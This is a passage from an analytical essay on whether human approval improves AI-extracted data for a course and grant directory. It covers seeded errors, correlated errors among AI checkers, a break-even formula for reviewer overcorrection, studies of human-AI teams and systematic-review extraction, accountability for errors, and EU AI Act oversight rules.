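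Seeding can change the behaviour it measures, because people catch more errors when errors are common. The ideal reviewer modelled earlier, with a d′ of 2 and a miss treated as ten times as bad as a false alarm, catches 44% of errors when 10 of 1,000 diffs are wrong. Adding 20 planted errors, and telling the reviewer how common errors now are, raises the detection rate to about 66%, but also raises the number of correct diffs flagged from 16 to about 55. The higher detection rate lasts only while the seeding continues, so an operator who stops planting errors should expect the reviewer to catch a smaller share of them.

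That makes continuous seeding more attractive than an occasional test, but it needs precautions. The software must keep a planted value out of the public record even if the reviewer accepts it, and should tell the reviewer about it straight afterwards so they can learn from it. Telling reviewers in advance that the queue contains planted errors, without identifying them, is fairer and probably better for morale.

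The operator can also seed errors earlier in the pipeline. If someone edits the deadline in copies of 20 snapshots and runs the extraction model on them, 20 diffs should appear. Each missing diff is a missed change, which no test of the reviewer could reveal. This takes none of the reviewer's time, and the operator can repeat it whenever the model or its instructions change.

### Second reviewers, human and AI

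Suppose the reviewer catches 60 of 100 wrong proposals. If a second reviewer is equally good and misses errors independently of the first, they will catch 24 of the remaining 40, for a total of 84. But if the second reviewer has similar blind spots and catches only 8 of the 40, the total is 68. In general, if the first reviewer has a detection rate of d₁ and the second catches a share s of the errors that the first missed,

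combined detection rate = d₁ + (1 − d₁)s

This formula doesn't include the second reviewer's overall detection rate. A second reviewer who catches only 30% of all errors, but catches the ones the first reviewer misses, adds more than one who catches 60% but finds nearly the same errors as the first.

Clinical researchers have long tried to keep checkers independent. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* describes a form of double entry in which two people type the data independently and a third resolves the discrepancies. Kosuri and colleagues' platform also uses two reviewers and a third person who adjudicates, but both reviewers start from the AI's answers. They fill in the same form without seeing each other's answers, which guards against one influencing the other, but they can still make the same errors because they saw the same suggestions.

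AI reviewers are much cheaper, and an operator could easily run five on every proposal. But their errors are often correlated too, even when they come from different developers. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from a system that checks marketing messages against rules. An older model, Llama-3-8B, sorted 441 messages into three categories, and GPT-4.1 then sorted them again without seeing the first answers.

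| | Messages | GPT-4.1 correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama was right | 219 | 167 (76%) |
| Llama was wrong | 222 | 48 (22%) |

GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of Llama's 222 mistakes and chose the same wrong category on 146. It was right on about 49% of all the messages, so it would have corrected around 108 of the mistakes if its errors had been independent of Llama's. Some of the 146 messages were probably hard for any model, and people may have mislabelled a few, but an operator who added GPT-4.1 as a second checker would get the same poor result either way.

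Showing GPT-4.1 the earlier answer made it less accurate. When the prompt included Llama's wrong category, GPT-4.1 corrected only 25 of the 222 mistakes (11%). When the researchers attached a wrong category to the messages Llama had got right, GPT-4.1's accuracy on them fell from 76% to 68%. In a separate test, seven of eight models rated texts lower on average when the prompt included a low earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random. Those prompts also described the text as a revision, so the score may not explain the whole effect.

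Telling the model to ignore the earlier result does not work reliably. A warning removed the loss of accuracy on the messages that Llama had got right, but it did not reduce the effect in a test of numerical scores, and neither did asking for step-by-step reasoning. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave out the earlier result. For the directory, this means giving the second model the snapshot and the field definitions and asking it to extract the value itself, which is in effect double entry by two models.

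Many AI checkers are instead given finished data and asked to find mistakes, which is closer to visual checking. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), the model that approved a table with swapped rows and columns caught only 2 of 39 planted errors. It confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates as correct. The same model had suggested 53 changes to the original table, which a second person had checked without finding any significant errors. The researchers thought 12 of those changes might add value. A long list of suggestions is therefore poor evidence that a checker has compared the data with its source.

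In Alharbi's test, two AI reviewers caught 12.1% of the planted errors. Adding one sentence that told them to cross-check claims raised this to 22.2%, which makes the instruction worth including, but more than three-quarters of the errors still went undetected. When reviewing normally, neither model caught any case where a paper stated a trend backwards, so running both would not have helped with those errors. A third step, in which one of the models acted as editor and decided whether to accept each paper, gave the same decisions as averaging the two reviewers' scores.

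The model in Stewart-Evans and colleagues' study dates from 2024, and those in Alharbi's are also well behind today's best. Current models would probably catch more. An operator can test this by running an AI checker on the same errors planted for the human reviewer.

An unreliable checker can still help decide what people review first. Jacobson and colleagues asked their extraction model whether each stored passage supported its value, and it flagged 32 of 69 wrong values and 30 of 224 correct ones. At these rates, it would flag about 167 of the directory's 1,000 diffs, of which 46 (28%) would be wrong, compared with 10% of the whole queue. The other 833 would still contain 54 errors, so the checker is a reasonable way to order the queue but doesn't justify skipping the rest. The researchers also treat it as an aid to triage.

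Checkers who work separately can still make the same mistake if they all read the same page. Five different models could each correctly extract the outdated $900 fee from the training provider's page. Emailing the provider could catch the error, but it takes more effort than another model run, and some providers won't reply. The directory would probably have to check only popular programmes this way, or email every provider just once or twice a year.

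## Whether human approval improves the data, and who answers for errors

The measures in the last section help reviewers catch more wrong proposals. But reviewers also change some correct proposals to wrong values. As the AI gets more accurate, there are fewer wrong proposals to fix, so if it is accurate enough, reviewers introduce more errors than they remove and the approval step makes the data worse.

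### The break-even error rate

Suppose a share e of the AI's proposals is wrong. The reviewer has a detection rate d and an overcorrection rate o, the share of correct proposals that the reviewer rejects or changes. For each proposal, review removes e × d errors on average and adds (1 − e) × o. It removes more than it adds only if

e × d > (1 − e) × o

which is the same as

e > o/(d + o)

With a detection rate of 60% and an overcorrection rate of 2%, the break-even point is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 proposals if the reviewer spends a minute on each.

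| Wrong before review | Errors fixed | Correct values spoiled | Wrong after review | Review time per error removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 | 24 minutes |
| 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 | 1.5 hours |
| 32 | 19 | 19 | 32 | No net gain |
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 | Net loss |

As the AI's error rate falls, reviewers spend much more time per error removed, well before review starts to make the data worse. When the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, that time nearly quadruples.

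The break-even point depends only on the ratio of the detection rate d to the overcorrection rate o, so small changes in overcorrection matter a lot. Raising detection from 60% to 90% lowers the break-even point to 2.2%, while cutting overcorrection from 2% to 0.5% instead lowers it to 0.8%.

The formula assumes that the reviewer correctly fixes every error they catch. In the invented directory, rejecting the $250,000 award fixes the error, because the old value of $20,000 is still right. But if a funder moves its deadline and the model proposes the wrong new date, rejecting the proposal leaves the old date, which is also wrong. If one in five caught errors stays wrong, the break-even point rises to 4%.

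It also assumes that every overcorrection makes a correct value wrong. That is roughly true when a reviewer rejects a correct deadline, but rewording a correct course description may do no harm.

The reviewer's response to a suspicious proposal matters even more. The reviewer modelled earlier, with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 1, flags 84% of wrong proposals and 16% of correct ones. If they reject everything they flag, the break-even point is 16%, so with 100 wrong proposals in 1,000 they would fix 84 values and spoil 143. If they instead open the source page for every flagged proposal, and this clears up all but one in 50 of the false alarms, overcorrection falls to about 0.3% and the break-even point to 0.4%.

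The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. If an AI error that gets through does ten times as much harm as an overcorrection, review is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.3%.

Review works less well in practice than the formula predicts, because reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, and records go out of date while they wait for approval.

Few operators know their overcorrection rate, but it is easier to measure than the detection rate because every overcorrection is among the proposals the reviewer rejected or changed. If 100 of the directory's 1,000 yearly diffs are wrong, the reviewer in the first table would reject or change 78 diffs, 18 of them overcorrections. A second person could check all 78 against the source in about four hours, at three minutes each. This would also undo most of the overcorrections, leaving about 40 wrong values instead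 of 58.

### How people checking AI compare with AI alone

Research is fairly encouraging for a team that copies data by hand and is considering AI with a human reviewer instead. It is much less encouraging about whether the reviewer improves on the AI alone, which is what a team that already has an AI pipeline needs to know.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better performer alone, whether human or AI, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as in an approval step.

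The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate on their own. When people were more accurate, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the screen design, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

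| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, the AI was wrong on 27 images in 100 and people using it were wrong on 10, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors (63%). In the hotel task, people overturned more right answers than wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though the experiment didn't test this.

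These experiments mostly predate LLMs, but the same researchers have since found much the same pattern in a meta-analysis limited to generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included AI working alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but that analysis was exploratory and cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

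*AutoAnalysis* is itself a dataset filled by AI agents, which searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. They call this a sanity check and say larger independent audits are needed. I would therefore give the 2026 figures somewhat less weight, although their close match with the earlier, conventional analysis is reassuring.

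### When better models don't lead to better work

If people limit what a human-AI combination can achieve, a better model may not improve the final result. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested this with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who did short professional tasks either without AI or with one of 13 LLMs. Experts graded the work out of 7. For tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also had the models answer alone.

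People working without AI averaged 3.52 on these tasks, and people using AI averaged about 4.35 whether their model was weak or strong. Models working alone scored about half a point higher for each tenfold increase in training compute. The weakest scored 3.3 to 3.7 and the best averaged more than 6, so people using AI scored higher than the weakest models alone but lower than the strongest.

Merali's conclusion that people actively degraded the best models' output may be too strong. Participants used a chatbot as they liked and may never have asked it for a complete answer. A grade of 5 also earned the full bonus, so they had no financial reason to aim for 6. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, so participants may have used better models to save time instead.

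Unlike a chatbot user, a reviewer at an approval gate starts with the AI's complete answer, which stays as it is unless the reviewer changes it. A lazy reviewer would therefore preserve a strong model's quality, while a lazy chatbot user might never obtain it. The experiment is a better guide to fields that reviewers tend to rewrite, such as course summaries, than to deadlines.

### Data extraction for systematic reviews

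Medical researchers who write systematic reviews have to copy figures from dozens of papers into a table, which is close to what the directory does. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) tested AI assistance within six reviews already under way. Across 9,341 data elements from 63 studies, they compared extraction by versions of Claude, verified by a person, with extraction done entirely by people.

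| | AI checked by a person | People only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, though the researchers found time hard to track consistently. The study is good evidence that a team copying data by hand could switch to AI with a reviewer and lose no accuracy. It doesn't show whether the reviewer improved accuracy, because it compared only these two methods. Missed data were the most common error in both methods, which fits the earlier evidence that omissions are hard to notice.

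Smaller studies also favour AI with a reviewer over people alone. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports that AI extraction plus human review took less than 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than human extraction. In *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, people did better correcting AI extractions than working from scratch, but only two took part.

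An operator needs to know the AI's error rate without review to judge whether the reviewer is worth keeping, and published figures vary widely. Training slides from Cochrane, a medical-review organisation, describe an earlier test by Gartlehner's group in which Claude made 6 errors in 160 data elements, or 3.75%. A reviewer who caught 60% of errors and spoiled 2% of correct values would lower that only to 3.4%. Because the sample was small, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%, so such a reviewer might have reduced errors a fair amount or increased them.

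Four of the six errors were missing data. If reviewers overlook most omissions, their overall detection rate could be closer to 30%, which would put the break-even point at about 6%.

Other tests found far more errors. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) cites studies in which GPT-4 got 18% of trial characteristics wrong and Claude got 25–30% wrong for binary outcomes, such as whether a patient survived. At those rates, even a mediocre reviewer would improve the data a great deal.

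Error rates also vary within a single project. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a health economics case study, AI-assisted extraction was incorrect for about 9% of patient characteristics and 25% of costs. An operator should therefore compare the error rate for each type of field with the break-even point separately. *What level of automation is “good enough”?* similarly recommends choosing among three levels of automation based on how complex the data are and how much harm an error could do.

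Most of these figures come from models that are well out of date. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but a better model doesn't make reviewers less likely to spoil a correct value, so more fields would fall below the break-even point.

*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes a plan to test a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 clinical trials. The researchers will check accuracy only where the AI-assisted team and the human-only team disagree. This saves a lot of work, but if both teams make the same error, it will count as correct.

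### Why the results differ by task

The studies above disagree partly because a person can check the answer in only some of the tasks. Someone judging a hotel review has no source to consult, so they can overrule the AI only with their own opinion, which is less accurate than the AI's. Someone checking a dose from a medical paper can look at the table it came from, so they don't need to be better than the AI at extraction in general to tell whether that value is right.

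In a course directory, a reviewer can check whether a fee is correct, but a rating such as "suitable for beginners" is largely a matter of judgment. The reviewer may change the rating because of personal taste, and the directory could end up less consistent than if the model had applied one definition throughout.

The same reviewer can therefore improve one field and damage another. If the model gets 5% of fees wrong, and the reviewer catches 80% of those errors but wrongly changes 0.5% of the correct fees, the error rate falls to about 1.5%. If the model also gets 5% of the beginner ratings wrong, and the reviewer catches 40% of those errors but wrongly changes 5% of the correct ratings, the error rate rises to almost 8%. Averaging the two error rates would hide this increase.

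### The case for a named person who can refuse

Suppose the model improves until it is wrong on only 1% of proposals, and tests show that the reviewer now adds errors. There would still be a case for giving a person authority over what the directory publishes, because somebody has to answer for it.

An applicant who misses a grant because of a wrong deadline may want an explanation, a correction and some assurance that it won't happen again. A named person can investigate, change how the directory works and face consequences for failing to do so. A model cannot be dismissed or sued, and an apology from it would mean little. If no person is named, the operator can blame the model and its developer can blame how the operator used it, leaving the applicant with nobody to hold responsible.

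A reviewer can also reject a record for reasons that nobody thought to write into the software. For example, a fraudulent grant might charge applicants a "processing fee". If the model correctly copies the name, deadline and award from the grant's page, the record passes every automatic check, and no measure of extraction accuracy would count it as an error. A reviewer who recognised the scam could keep it out of the directory, which might prevent more harm than fixing a dozen wrong dates.

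Cochrane and three similar research organisations have jointly stated that researchers remain responsible for their final output when they use AI, according to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*.

Being responsible for errors doesn't require a person to approve every value. A named manager could answer for the whole pipeline, respond to complaints and shut the system down if it malfunctioned. To refuse a fraudulent programme, someone does have to look at it before it goes live, but that applies mainly to new records. For routine updates to a funder already in the directory, the need for responsibility is more a reason to put someone in charge than to have someone approve each change.

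### How oversight can protect a bad system

Making a person responsible for errors can also become a reason to keep a system that should not be in use. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents on government use of algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to depart from the algorithm's advice, and others call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

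Green argues that most evidence shows people can't do what these policies expect of them. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Many American judges have instead overridden algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, often in ways that increased racial disparities.

Green's second objection is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court was worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, but it let judges consider the scores in sentencing if they used their own discretion and received a list of warnings about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason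 to use a score if judges would make the same decisions without it, and that a score meant to improve decisions has to influence them, so its flaws matter.

Some guidance treats frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its decisions. The break-even formula shows why this test is risky. If the AI is wrong on 1% of proposals, a perfect reviewer would change only 1% of them. A reviewer who had to change 5% to look independent would spoil at least four correct values for every error they fixed.

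Green proposes that before using any algorithm, agencies justify it in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and get public approval. Public approval would be excessive for a small directory, but publishing the reviewer's detection and overcorrection rates would follow the same principle.

His first objection applies less to data extraction than to criminal justice, because a reviewer can look up a deadline, while a judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend. His second objection applies fully. If a "human-reviewed" label makes users trust a directory more, and nobody has measured what the review achieves, the label may improve the directory's reputation more than its accuracy.

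### When the reviewer takes the blame

An approval step also records who clicked "accept", which makes it easy to blame that person for any later error. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its designers.

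One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generators, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

The operators' actions did make the accident worse, and a *Los Angeles Times* headline two weeks later read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". But a pipe that clogged on the day of the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish argues that focusing on the operators hid the role of managers, designers and regulators.

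The directory's reviewer could easily end up in a similar position. They can only judge what the screen shows, and somebody else chose the model, the layout of the diff and the number of proposals per cycle. It would be fairer to assign responsibility to whoever could have prevented the error.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
| --- | --- |
| The system missed a change, so no diff appeared | Whoever runs the extraction software |
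| The reviewer accepted a wrong fee with the right one quoted beside it | The reviewer |
| The reviewer accepted a wrong fee while rushing through 160 diffs | Mainly the manager who set the workload |
| The deadline changed after approval and nobody checked again | Whoever set the scrape cycle |
| The provider forgot to update its own page | Mainly the provider |

The case for a named person still stands, but this limits who that person should be. Holding the reviewer to account is reasonable only if they can see the source, have time to read it, and can refuse approval without their manager penalising them. Otherwise, the record should name the manager.

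### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known legal duty of human oversight, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly mentions. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

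Article 14's requirements are sensible, but the trial in Pakistan with doctors trained to use AI suggests that awareness alone may achieve little. The article also sets no minimum rate for detecting errors.

The duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and access to public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

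Most data pipelines fall outside these rules. A directory of courses and grants, for example, is not a listed use. Even within a listed area, the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and its introductory text gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people. A pipeline can also face a duty if its data are used to train or test a high-risk system, because developers of those systems must make such data as free of errors as possible.

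The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Automatically refusing somebody's application could be such a decision, but publishing a grant deadline is not. Green warns that a superficial human check may be enough to avoid this restriction, at least by the letter of the law. He also cites a Washington State law that lets public agencies use facial recognition in certain cases, but only if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review".

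The rules that cover ordinary datasets tend to require accuracy rather than human approval. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, which would include the contact names in a directory. The 90-day rule for US health insurers' directories applies whether a person or an AI fills in the listings. An insurer that published outdated phone numbers could not defend itself by saying that a person had approved each one.

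It can be hard to tell whether a task is narrow and procedural, as the Portuguese system for energy-efficiency grants shows. Copying a figure from an invoice looks like such a task, but the figure helps determine whether a householder gets their money back. An operator in that position should get legal advice about the whole process, including what happens to the data after extraction.
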